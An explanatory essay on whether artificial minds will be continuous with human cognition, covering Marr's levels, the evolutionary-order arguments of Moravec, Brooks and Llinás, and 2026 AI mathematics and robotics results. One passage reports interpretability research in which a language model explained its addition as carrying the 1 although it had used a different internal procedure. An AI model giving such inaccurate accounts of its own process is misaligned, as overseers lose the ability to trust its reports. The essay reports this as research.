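# Will artificial minds be continuous with human cognition or structurally different?

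## What would make an artificial mind continuous with human cognition, or structurally different?

Researchers in cognitive science, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether artificial minds will work much as human minds do or in ways of their own. For a long time they could hardly test this, because the only minds they could study were those of humans and other animals, which all share a distant ancestry and have bodies to keep alive. AI systems now write, reason and solve problems without that ancestry or such a body. In this debate, "mind" usually means only an organised capacity to take in information, reason about it and act on it, which leaves open whether the system is conscious.

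According to the continuity thesis, artificial minds will share the basic organisation of human and animal cognition. According to the structural-difference thesis, they can be, or will be, organised in ways that no biological mind is. The philosopher Aaron Sloman's picture of human minds as one region in a space of possible minds fits the second thesis. So does *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", and that it comes from a process so unlike the one behind human intelligence that nobody can assume it will generalise from human principles as a person would. Rob Long, who directs a research organisation on AI consciousness, told TIME for *Why Experts Can’t Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind* (2026) that the word "alien" fits in the sense that the intelligence is foreign to us, but that it can hide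 how much systems trained on human data reflect humanity.

Pachocki and Long may not disagree, because Pachocki is talking about the process that produces the system and Long is talking about what goes into it. In much of the dispute over artificial minds, people are similarly talking about different things, and sorting this out requires defining some terms.

### Networks, training and representations

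Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through (a "weight"), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The output goes on to the next layer. The units are called neurons, but they only loosely resemble nerve cells. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) traces them to a simplified model of the nerve cell from 1943. It also finds no convincing evidence that brains learn by back-propagation, the method most networks use to adjust their weights.

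Training is that adjustment. The network produces an output, and the training program measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the procedure that the network ends up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers may come to detect edges while deeper layers combine edges into faces and objects.

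A representation is an internal state that stands for something and is used in processing. A pattern of activity that accompanies edges in an image, but that no later layer depends on, would not count. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a direct test for use. When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found internal activity corresponding to Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

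A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the network's layers revise each list using the text before it, so that "bat" loses its animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. The network then gives a probability for every token that could come next. Developers usually train the model further, first to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. They often then train it to work through problems in intermediate steps, rewarding correct results. Training a model to predict text pulls it towards what people write, but rewarding it for a correct proof does not necessarily do so.

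### One sum at three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can study any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and representations the system uses to solve it. The implementation level covers the material that carries out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI.

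Suppose a child, an abacus user and a calculator all add 36 and 59. The child writes one number under the other, adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, and adds up the tens to get 95. A practised abacus user may start with the tens, adding five of them to 36 to make 86. The units rod has no room for another nine, so the user adds a ten and takes away a one, which gives 95. A calculator that works in binary stores the numbers as 100100 and 111011. It adds them column by column, carries once, at the far left, and gets 1011111, which the screen shows as 95.

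At the computational level, the child, the abacus user and the calculator all do the same thing, which is add. At the algorithmic level, they follow three different procedures. At the implementation level, the child uses nerve cells and a pencil, the abacus user uses beads and trained hands, and the calculator uses transistors. Some calculators, however, store decimal digits and carry tens, so they follow roughly the child's procedure in a different material. The question of whether a calculator adds "like" a child therefore needs a separate answer at each level.

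The same system could therefore be continuous with human cognition in what it computes and structurally different in how it computes it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives a current example. Cognitive scientists have long explained human reasoning by rules that operate on symbols, and neural networks now show much of the same behaviour without anyone having built in such rules. That weakens the case that people reason by applying these rules. But the networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems, so symbols may still be the right way to describe the problem the networks solve.

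Likeness at the computational level is easy to achieve, since any two devices that do sums have it. A silicon machine will almost certainly differ from a brain in material. The interesting disagreement is therefore mostly about the algorithmic level. But Marr's implementation level combines three things that *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates: the causal structure of the material, the functions that serve a living body, and the way an organism is coupled to its surroundings. A walking robot with cameras shares no material with a dog, but it may be coupled to its surroundings in a rather similar way. A difference in material therefore does not refute a case for continuity that rests on having a body.

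### Four things that "alike" can mean

Marr's levels describe a system as it is but not how it came to be that way. Tomaso Poggio, who worked out the original scheme with Marr, later regarded this as an omission, and in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) he put learning and evolution at the top of the list of levels. An artificial mind could therefore be like a human one in its origin. This is distinct from being like it in internal organisation, behaviour, or strengths and weaknesses.

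A shared origin does not guarantee similar organisation, and the octopus is the standard example. Humans and octopuses descend from a common ancestor, but more than 500 million years of evolution separate them, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch told IFLScience, and their brains are organised very differently. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in a passage that Big Think quotes, calls the octopus mind "an independently created evolutionary experiment", but still regards the animal as our kin in a way that AI may never be.

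Biologists distinguish traits that two species share by descent from traits that evolved separately, which they call convergent evolution. The bones of a human arm and a bat's wing correspond because a common ancestor had a forelimb with those bones. Human and octopus eyes both focus light through a lens onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, but they evolved separately, since the common ancestor had no such eye. When a trait evolves twice, that suggests the problem favours that solution, whereas a trait shared by descent may simply have been inherited.

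Machines have no place in this family tree, but a likeness between a language model and a human is not necessarily convergence. A model trained on human writing may have picked up a habit of thought from it, which is closer to inheritance than to independent discovery.

Similar behaviour does not guarantee similar organisation. When asked how it added 36 and 59, the model that Anthropic studied produced an explanation that involved carrying the 1, although it had used a different internal procedure. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "they think like humans" and "they do not understand anything" as opposite mistakes. The first infers human-like understanding from fluent performance, and the second infers an absence of understanding from the training objective and the lack of a body. Both overlook what the systems can do. They can carry out multistep reasoning in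 limited domains, but they lack the lasting, continually updated inner state that people have.

Finally, two systems can do equally well on a task and still find different things hard. In one test of whether children understand that others can have false beliefs, a bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", and the child must say what someone who has only read the label will think is inside. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, could pass the usual form of this test. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to recognise that the person could see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann report a follow-up in which spelling out what transparency implies removed many of these errors, so the model may have lacked knowledge of bags more than knowledge of beliefs. Either way, a person familiar with transparent bags would be unlikely to make this mistake.

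Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29. Children who can count to 30 don't have this problem. GPT-4 probably did because it had learned to predict text, and "30" appears in text more often than "29". So even at the computational level, GPT-4 had less in common with people than it seemed, because the experimenters had set a counting task but training had prepared it to predict text. Yet some of GPT-4's other weaknesses were similar to people's. For example, its probability judgements about related events were inconsistent with one another in much the same pattern as people's are.

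Answering the question in one of the four senses does not answer it in the others, and an unfamiliar mix of abilities is weak evidence that a mind is organised in an alien way. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a system can exceed human capabilities in recognisable ways, and can have goals that nobody intended but that people can still describe in ordinary terms.

### Three reasons to expect likeness

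People who expect artificial minds to resemble ours do so for at least three reasons, and these predict different things.

In the history of animals, perception, movement and a sense of time came long before reasoning, which was built on top of them. The order argument holds that if machines must acquire these abilities in the same order, their reasoning will rest on similar foundations and resemble ours. The roboticist Hans Moravec's 1984 essay is an early source. A machine that reasons well but perceives and moves badly would count against the first step, that machines must follow this order. By the end of 2025, leading AI systems were good candidates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they performed at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions, while most experts agreed that AI could not do useful household work. A defender can reply that these systems borrowed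 their reasoning from people who did have bodies. That may be true, but it would mean that the systems got from text what the argument says machines must develop themselves. The second step, that the same order leads to similar reasoning, would fail if a machine acquired perception and movement first and still reasoned in an unfamiliar way.

The shared-problem argument does not depend on history. Minds that face the same world and the same tasks will arrive at similar solutions, because few solutions work. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn this into mathematics for pairs of networks with similar layered designs. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear transformation plus a shift turns the activity of one into that of the other, and strongly aligned if individual units match up one to one, apart from scale. They prove that weak alignment at two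 neighbouring layers forces some strong alignment at the earlier one. In the exact case, the share of matched units is at least

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number of units that any network of that design must really use there to solve the task. The number *m* is their measure of how hard the task is. If a task needs 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of them match. In a layer of 1,000 units the same task guarantees only 8%. A second set of theorems shows that, for minimal solutions to hard tasks, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back through the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial and biological networks is "probably inevitable".

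The proof needs hard tasks and networks with little spare capacity, and it is an open question how closely brains or large commercial models meet the second condition. The argument would be weakened if two systems solved the same hard problem equally well but no such mapping connected their internal organisations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) provides some evidence in this direction. It found that language models represent their inputs similarly but diverge in the processing that leads to an answer. They were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of similarity), so part of the similarity came from a shared design rather than a shared problem.

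*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that several quite different kinds of language model learn to represent numbers by features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. These periods all divide ten, the base in which people write numbers, so the similarity between the models may reflect our notation as much as arithmetic.

According to the training-data argument, systems trained on human writing take over human patterns of thought, regardless of the order in which they acquire their abilities or what the world demands of them. If so, they should show human errors as well as human skills. Ku and colleagues note one such error: language models, like people, more readily judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion. Unlike the other two arguments, this one gives no reason to expect a machine that learned only from cameras and motors to resemble us. Errors that no human writer makes, such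 as GPT-4's trouble with 29, count against it. It would also be weakened if human-like habits faded as developers rewarded correct answers and relied less on imitation. And if a network that had never seen human writing showed the same bias as language models and people, human text would no longer be needed to explain that bias, which would support the shared-problem argument instead.

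## Why would evolution's early work on movement and perception shape machine minds?

Animals could see, move and time their movements hundreds of millions of years before any could prove a theorem. The roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks and the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás each thought this sequence shows what intelligence is made of. They drew different conclusions, and only Moravec predicted that machines would come to resemble us.

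### Moravec's roving robots

*Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) begins with the observation that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility". An animal that travels keeps meeting new things, and a wrong or badly timed move can kill it. One that stays put meets less variety, and its actions tend to have the same effects each time, so natural selection should reward flexible behaviour more strongly in animals that travel. Moravec's clearest evidence comes from molluscs. Most are shellfish that hardly move, but octopuses and squid, which roam the sea, have big brains and excellent eyes.

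Moravec argues that engineers who build mobile robots face similar pressures. Early camera programs could find bright blocks on a dark tabletop, but they were useless to the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that had to cross cluttered rooms. After several other approaches failed, the Cart's programmers combined many overlapping measurements into a three-dimensional map, without trying to recognise objects. They also needed a different kind of control program. The languages used for factory arms ran through a fixed sequence of steps, but a mobile robot keeps meeting surprises and needs routines that can interrupt one another. Moravec concludes that intelligent robots will "of necessity be more like animals and humans", even in having recognisable emotions and irrationalities.

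The parallel between evolution and robotics is looser than "of necessity" suggests. Animals that fall off cliffs leave fewer descendants, but when a robot falls, an engineer rewrites the program or gives up and builds something easier. Moravec reports that most builders of robot arms had given up and turned to specialised assembly-line machines because these made more money. The pressure to improve movement and perception therefore lasts only as long as someone insists on building a robot that roams.

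### Was the robot afraid?

Moravec's evidence for robot emotions is a story about Uranus, a machine that Carnegie Mellon University was then developing. In a companion essay, *Mobile Robots*, Moravec (1984) calls the story a thought experiment that the laboratory hoped to carry out soon.

Someone tells a robot to go down the hall to the third door, go in, find a cup and bring it back. A program called Go-Fetch-Cup follows the wall and counts doors. It counts the first door correctly, but the door recogniser misses the second, which is poorly lit and has garish posters on it. The robot therefore counts the real third door as the second and passes it. It counts the next door, which is open, as the third and starts to go through it into a stairwell.

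Two other programs have been running all along. Detect-Cliff combines camera, sonar and infrared readings of the ground into an estimate of how likely it is that a drop is nearby. Deal-with-Cliff keeps checking that estimate and raises its own priority as the estimate rises. When its priority passes that of Go-Fetch-Cup, it takes over the motors, slows or stops the robot, measures the drop more often and backs away.

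An onlooker might say that the robot was determined to go through the door, then saw the stairs and was so frightened that it forgot what it was doing. Moravec thinks it would be wrong to correct the onlooker. An octopus chasing a meal will similarly break off at a hint of danger, and most people don't mind calling that fear, although the octopus's nervous system evolved separately from ours. Moravec calls the similarity between the vertebrate, the mollusc and the robot convergent evolution.

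Uranus's programs do some of what fear does in an animal. They interrupt the current goal, turn the sensors on the threat and produce a retreat, and they respond to an uncertain estimate of danger. A lift door that reopens when a hand breaks its light beam also interrupts an action for safety, but nobody thinks the door is frightened. The robot is somewhat closer to fear than the door is, because its estimate is graded and its programs compete for control, but it still lacks a good deal. A frightened animal usually stays wary for a while and learns to avoid the place. In the program as Moravec sketches it, nothing corrects the door count, and Go-Fetch-Cup stays pending during the retreat. Once the robot has backed off, the cliff number should fall and Go-Fetch-Cup should regain control, still treating the stairwell as the third door. The robot would presumably set off for the stairs again.

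Moravec's best defence is in *Mobile Robots*, where he writes that the robot's behaviour is the correct course of action for anything that must act on uncertain data in a dangerous world. If so, the robot and the octopus have something real in common at Marr's computational level, and perhaps share part of a procedure too. This similarity is less than "fear" normally implies, and it leaves open whether the robot feels anything. It is also a doubtful case of convergence, because the programmers who wrote Detect-Cliff already knew that stairs are dangerous.

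The defence also changes the argument. Uranus backs away from the stairs because it can fall down them, and it would have the same reason to do so if its builders had taught it chess first. The likeness therefore comes from the shared problem, not from the order in which the robot acquired its abilities.

### A billion years of seeing, a few thousand of thinking

Moravec supports the order itself with a puzzle about speed. In 1984 an average computer could add a million large numbers a second, and "expert systems", programs that reasoned within a narrow specialty, worked at about human speed. Yet the Cart stopped to compute for about fifteen minutes before each metre of travel, and took five hours to cross a large room.

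Moravec argues that evolution has worked on the senses and muscles for a billion years and on common-sense reasoning for perhaps a million. He calls deep abstract thinking "little more than a parlor trick" that people developed culturally over a few thousand years. Large parts of the brain handle perception and movement very efficiently, so computers cannot keep up, but we perform newer functions such as abstract thinking so wastefully that a modest machine can compete. He estimates that one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could sum a thousand numbers a second. Researchers later named this pattern Moravec's paradox.

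Moravec then tries to put a figure on the gap, using the retina, the best understood part of the visual system. Its neurons carry out a series of simple operations on each image, such as picking out edges and motion. Moravec takes the visual cortex to be a thousand times deeper than the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, assumes that it does as much computing for its size, and allows ten images a second. The number of retinal operations the cortex does in an hour is then

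$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times 3{,}600 = 36{,}000{,}000$$

Moravec's essay puts the speed of the visual system at 3 million operations an hour, an error repeated in *Mobile Robots*; the correct figure is 36 million. A typical computer needed about two minutes for one operation, or 30 an hour, so vision was 100,000 times faster by the printed figure and 1.2 million times faster by the corrected one. Moravec took the whole brain to be about ten times larger than the visual system, which makes the brain one million times faster than the computer by the printed figure and 12 million times faster by the corrected one.

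Moravec based his forecast on this gap and on his claim that computers had gained a factor of 1,000 in speed per dollar every decade. If AI programs shared fully in that growth, a millionfold gap would close in twenty years, by about 2004. The corrected gap would take about 24 years, so the error matters much less than the assumed growth rate. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that pace, the corrected gap would have taken about 47 years to close, until 2031.

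The 1991 essay also puts the brain at ten trillion operations a second. The corrected 1984 figures give a similar number if the typical computer did a million operations a second. The date for human-like reasoning moved to the 2030s, after stages in which robots would match reptiles, then small mammals, then monkeys. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have hardware equal to the brain in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. In August 2003, when the original twenty years were nearly up, Moravec (2003) described minds for robot servants in *Robots, After All* as still "frustratingly out of reach".

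This counts against the forecast more than against the argument about order. The 1984 date was based on the assumption that computing power was the main thing missing. If perception and movement are as hard as Moravec said, it makes sense that they took longer.

### Brooks's layers

Brooks, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar argument from evolution in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). In Brooks's chronology, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. (Biologists now usually put our species at about 300,000 years.) Writing is only around 5,000 years old. Because evolution spent far longer on moving around in a changing world and sensing enough of it to survive, Brooks inferred that these abilities must be the harder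 part, and that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once a creature has them.

Brooks turned the inference into a way of building robots. One early controller had three layers, each made of small, simple programs that passed messages to one another. The lowest layer used sonar to avoid collisions, halting the robot if something was directly ahead and steering it away from anything close. This layer worked by itself, and Brooks tested it on a real robot before adding another. The second layer chose a new direction to wander in about every ten seconds, combined it with the push away from obstacles, and overrode the lowest layer's steering with the result. The third looked for distant places and headed for them, overriding the wandering when it had a destination. All three layers ran at once, and the robot still avoided obstacles if the top one failed. None of the layers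 contained a full model of the room.

Brooks's layering resembles evolution in that each new layer leaves the old ones in place and working, but Brooks didn't press the comparison very hard. Jordanous (2020), in a history of the paper's influence, quotes a description of the layering as a "very approximate hand waving model of evolution", as well as Brooks's admission that there is "no a priori guarantee" that useful overall behaviour will always emerge from small units. Brooks also didn't predict that the results would be like us, and in the 1991 paper disclaims any particular interest in how human beings work. For Brooks, the evolutionary sequence was a way to make robots that function in the world, and other ways might work too.

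### Llinás and the sea squirt

In *I of the Vortex*, Llinás (2002) argues that only multicellular creatures that move actively need a nervous system; plants do very well without one. Moving is dangerous without some idea of what lies ahead, so he concludes that a brain's basic job is to predict, quickly enough for the muscles to act. Before you lift a carton of milk, your brain has already estimated how heavy and slippery it is, and it corrects the estimate as your hand takes the weight.

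Llinás goes further and describes the mind as movement that has become internal. On this view, thought is a kind of preparation for action, even when no action follows. Llinás answered "Absolutely" when an interviewer asked whether the need to move drives all of cognition.

The main example is the sea squirt. Its larva looks like a tadpole and swims for a day or less, guided by a balance organ, a patch of light-sensitive skin and a cluster of about 300 brain-like cells. It then attaches itself head first to a solid surface, digests most of its brain and filters seawater for the rest of its life. Llinás describes the adult as having no true nervous system beyond what filtering requires, and concludes that only creatures that move actively have nervous systems.

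The second half of this popular story is misleading. NeuroDojo's *Eating your own brain* (2010) quotes a 2005 review by the biologists Mackie and Burighel, who wrote that adult sea squirts have "perfectly good brains", ten times larger than those of the larvae. In *Ciona*, the sea squirt that biologists study most, the larva's entire central nervous system has 177 neurons, according to *Wriggling sea squirt larvae teach us how nerves...*. Zeng, Gyoja and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization* that the adult brain develops from progenitor cells in the larval one. They mapped gene activity in the adult brain and found an outer cortex and an inner medulla with different specialisations. In *The nervous system of the adult ascidian Ciona intestinalis Type A*, Osugi, Sasakura and Satake (2017) traced 18 main nerves from the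 adult brain to the body wall and the two siphons, the openings through which the animal draws in and expels water.

Adult *Ciona* use their brains for more than filtering water. In *Embodied postural dynamics underlie behavioral diversity in a benthic sessile chordate*, Tolstenkov, Norland and Chatzigeorgiou (2026) filmed adults, tracked their body outlines with software, and identified 16 recurring patterns of behaviour. The animals contracted fully when poked near the oral siphon. A jet of water had no such immediate effect, but it made contractions more likely about five minutes later. The researchers call it a misconception that an animal needs no brain if it stays in one place.

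Their results also give Llinás a reply. In all 16 patterns, the animal uses its muscles to change posture. A sea squirt that never travels still has to decide when to squeeze and when to open, so its brain may exist to guide movement after all. But this reply doesn't help Moravec, who argued that *roaming* makes animals clever. He allots about a hundred neurons to animals that stay put and a thousand to slugs and worms. The sea squirt, however, has 177 neurons while it roams and ten times as many, probably well over a thousand, after it settles. If "movement" includes opening and closing a siphon, nearly every animal moves, so movement can't explain why only some became intelligent.

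### The argument in six steps

None of the three writers states the whole order argument, but their claims fit together as follows.

1. In the history of animals, perception, movement and a sense of time came long before abstract reasoning, which grew out of them.
2. Evolution took so long over perception and movement because they are the harder part of intelligence.
3. A machine that is to reason about the world as flexibly as people do must therefore acquire perception, movement and a sense of time first.
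4. A machine that acquires them faces the same problems as a moving animal and will arrive at similar mechanisms.
5. Reasoning that rests on similar mechanisms will have a similar organisation.
6. So machines that reason flexibly about the world will share the basic organisation of human and animal cognition.

The history in the first step is sound in outline, whatever the exact dates. The trouble lies in what the argument draws from it.

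### Does "evolved first" mean "needed first"?

Natural selection cannot favor a trait because it will be useful later. Each of our ancestors had to survive with the abilities it had, and an animal that could reason but not move would have starved. A computer doesn't need to move to keep running, because people supply its electricity. So movement and perception may have evolved before reasoning because animals needed them to survive, not because reasoning depends on them.

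Moravec's history of the field gives some support to this objection. The first AI programs proved theorems and played games "almost on the first try", before any computer could pick out a teacup. Moravec also makes a weaker claim by the end of *Robots That Rove*, calling building up from mobile robots the "surest bet" because animals that evolved intelligence independently show that a gradual route exists. This doesn't rule out other routes, and Moravec grants that starting from reasoning might work too and expects the two approaches to meet in the middle.

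The best reply is that those early programs never reasoned about the world at all. In 1991, Moravec pointed out that they worked on small amounts of clean information that people had prepared for them, and that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. A person had already done the perceiving and decided what counted as a symptom. The criticism is fair to those programs, but it shows only that reasoning about the world depends on someone's perception, which need not be the reasoner's own.

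A machine can get the results second-hand from text. Moravec's dates make this less surprising, because people pass on a cultural skill that is only a few thousand years old largely through teaching and writing.

Llinás could answer that flexible thought depends on prediction, which began with movement. That may well be true of animals, but language models predict text without moving, so a system can acquire some form of prediction in another way.

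### Is an old ability a complex one?

Brooks treats the time evolution took as a measure of difficulty, but nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first vertebrates appeared. For most of that time, there were no animals to perceive anything. A fairer comparison is between the roughly 550 million years of vertebrate life and the last few million years, and the first period is still far longer.

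Even then, duration would measure difficulty only if selection had been improving perception throughout. An ability can also be old because a simple version of it is easy to evolve and immediately useful. The *Ciona* larva, which has 177 neurons, swims up towards the surface and later seeks out a dimly lit place to settle. It can also get used to a repeated stimulus, according to *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks*. Late appearance is just as ambiguous, because abstract reasoning took longer to appear than almost any other ability, as we would also expect if it were very hard to evolve.

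Brooks's defenders can argue that human reasoning must mostly reuse what earlier apes already had, because the last few million years gave selection little time to build large new structures. This is a good point, but what we reuse could be the machinery of seeing and moving, or it could be a general capacity for learning that a machine might have without that machinery.

Better evidence that perception and movement are difficult comes from outside the evolutionary record. Moravec's retina estimate depends on how much computing the tissue does, whatever its age, and the Cart took five hours to cross a room. Both abilities were clearly hard for the computers of 1984. But this is a problem for the order argument, because engineers who can choose will often do the easier thing first. If reasoning is the easy part, we should expect machines to reason before they can see and move well, unless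 reasoning depends on seeing and moving, and the difficulty of perception can't establish that it does.

### Does a shared need produce a shared mechanism?

Moravec and Brooks both wanted robots that could cross a room without hitting anything, but they organised their controllers quite differently. In Moravec's design for Uranus, the programs share a common store of data, and the planning programs consult an internal model of the surroundings to compare possible moves. Brooks used no central model. In his design, according to a passage in Jordanous's history, "the state of the world determines the action" to a large extent.

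Llinás gives the example of the rhythms behind walking and breathing. In vertebrates, circuits in the spinal cord and brain stem produce these rhythms without instructions from the senses, which only adjust them. Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist Graham Brown found that animals could still produce an organised gait after surgeons had cut the sensory nerves from their legs. Invertebrates have rhythms with similar dynamics, but quite different anatomy generates them. How similar the two groups seem therefore depends on whether we compare their rhythms or their anatomy. The octopus brain, which evolved separately from vertebrate brains, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

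A defender of the order argument can reply that crossing a room is too easy a test. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems imply that harder tasks leave less room for different solutions, at least among networks with similar layered designs. Many controllers can avoid a sofa, but perhaps only a few could climb through a forest like a monkey. This would explain why Moravec expected robots to become more similar to animals as they became more complex. The claim can be tested by checking whether the internal organisation of robot controllers becomes more animal-like as their skill improves. If it does, the shared problem would again explain the similarity, whichever ability the robots acquired first.

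Llinás offers a reason to think that movement also shapes reasoning. If thought is internalised movement, a creature that moves as we do should think somewhat as we do. Moravec's later forecast in *The Universal Robot* gives a reason to doubt this. In it, robotics supplies perception, movement and a simulator of the robot's surroundings, and engineers attach to the simulator a reasoning program developed separately in conventional AI. Moravec expected the combination to resemble us in some ways and in others to be "like nothing the world has seen before". The reasoning program would depend on perception for information but would not be organised like it, just as a shop's accounting program uses data from barcode scanners but works very differently from them.

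Llinás would probably object that a brain has no clean boundary between perceiving and reasoning. We should expect this of brains, because evolution had to build the later parts out of the earlier ones. Engineers can separate the two in a machine. But they can also train a single network to move and to reason by adjusting the same weights, and Llinás's argument is much more plausible for that kind of machine.

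## Has artificial intelligence developed in the order that evolution did?

The order argument is that a machine must acquire perception and movement before it can reason flexibly about the world. Researchers have worked on all three abilities since the 1950s, so the history of AI is a test of this claim.

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give one a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility (quoted in Narayanan 2026, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, compares a few abilities at one moment. People often quote it more broadly, as a general law that whatever is hard for us is easy for machines and the other way round. Perception and mobility have had rather different histories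 since 1988.

### Proofs without bodies

In 2026, AI reasoning went far beyond checkers. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, took 88 hours to find a proof. The proof, which a computer checked, shows that the equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force, which the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime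 numbers are distributed, also appeared that month.

AI's recent success on open problems has not been limited to those that a single counterexample can settle. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

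### Brackets, dishes and laundry

Robots also improved quickly in 2026, but from a much lower level. On 10 November, Google DeepMind released a robot controller that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable so far. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

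This work is useful, but it is a single task with a limited range of parts. DeepMind's laboratory tests covered more than 200 tasks, with uneven results. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, compares the new controller with an earlier one. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to only 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

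Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a wider test, using general language models not built specially for robots. The company gave each model control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks were to play a given melody on a toy piano, find and play a checkmate in one move, add a number on an abacus, carry a box to a shelf, load a dish into a dishwasher, put laundry into a washing machine, fit a part onto a cart, pour water through a coffee dripper, water some plants, and walk to a goal. Each model had five practice episodes per task and then ten scored ones, with a new room, lighting and layout every time.

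The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of the piano, abacus, cart and walking tasks, but in only 21 of 60 episodes of the other six tasks. Every model reached the goal in every walking episode. No model got any laundry into the machine, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes across all the models.

Moravec's comparison with a one-year-old gives an odd result here. No one-year-old can find a checkmate or play a melody on request, and many can barely walk, but plenty of toddlers can drop a sock into a washing machine. The difference may lie in the objects, since a piano key stays in place and moves in one direction, while a shirt changes shape whenever a hand touches it.

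In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) conclude that the paradox "holds in a new form". They write that AI systems pass medical exams, but no system can crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They think scaling up current methods is unlikely to close the gap, because physical action requires continuous control with noisy, partial information, and mistakes cannot be undone.

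Recent progress makes their forecast less certain than their description. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot controllers, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best controller completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every controller built specifically for robots. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

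### From camera image to motor command

Controllers like Gemini Robotics 2.5 are vision-language-action models, which turn visual information and instructions into motor commands (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (Hoffmann and Patni, 2025) describes how an early example, RT-X, does this.

1. A camera above the robot's shoulder takes pictures, and a person gives an instruction such as "pick up the orange fruit".
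2. The network turns the pictures and the words into lists of numbers, and its layers combine them, so that the words "orange fruit" can affect how it processes the part of the image where the fruit is.
3. The network outputs seven numbers. Three give the gripper's position, three give its orientation, and one says how far open it should be. Each number has 256 possible values, so choosing a movement is rather like choosing the next word from a very small vocabulary.
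4. Conventional control software works out how to move the joints, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats three to ten times a second.

The training data usually come from people who steer robots by remote control. Training adjusts the network's weights until its seven numbers resemble the operator's action in the same situation, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

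The result is fairly coarse. If the sideways axis covers a metre, each of the 256 values stands for a strip about 4 millimetres wide. At three commands a second, a cup that slips from the gripper can fall half a metre before the next command arrives. Newer systems do more and often divide the work between models. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, one model kept track of the overall job while another moved the arms and hands.

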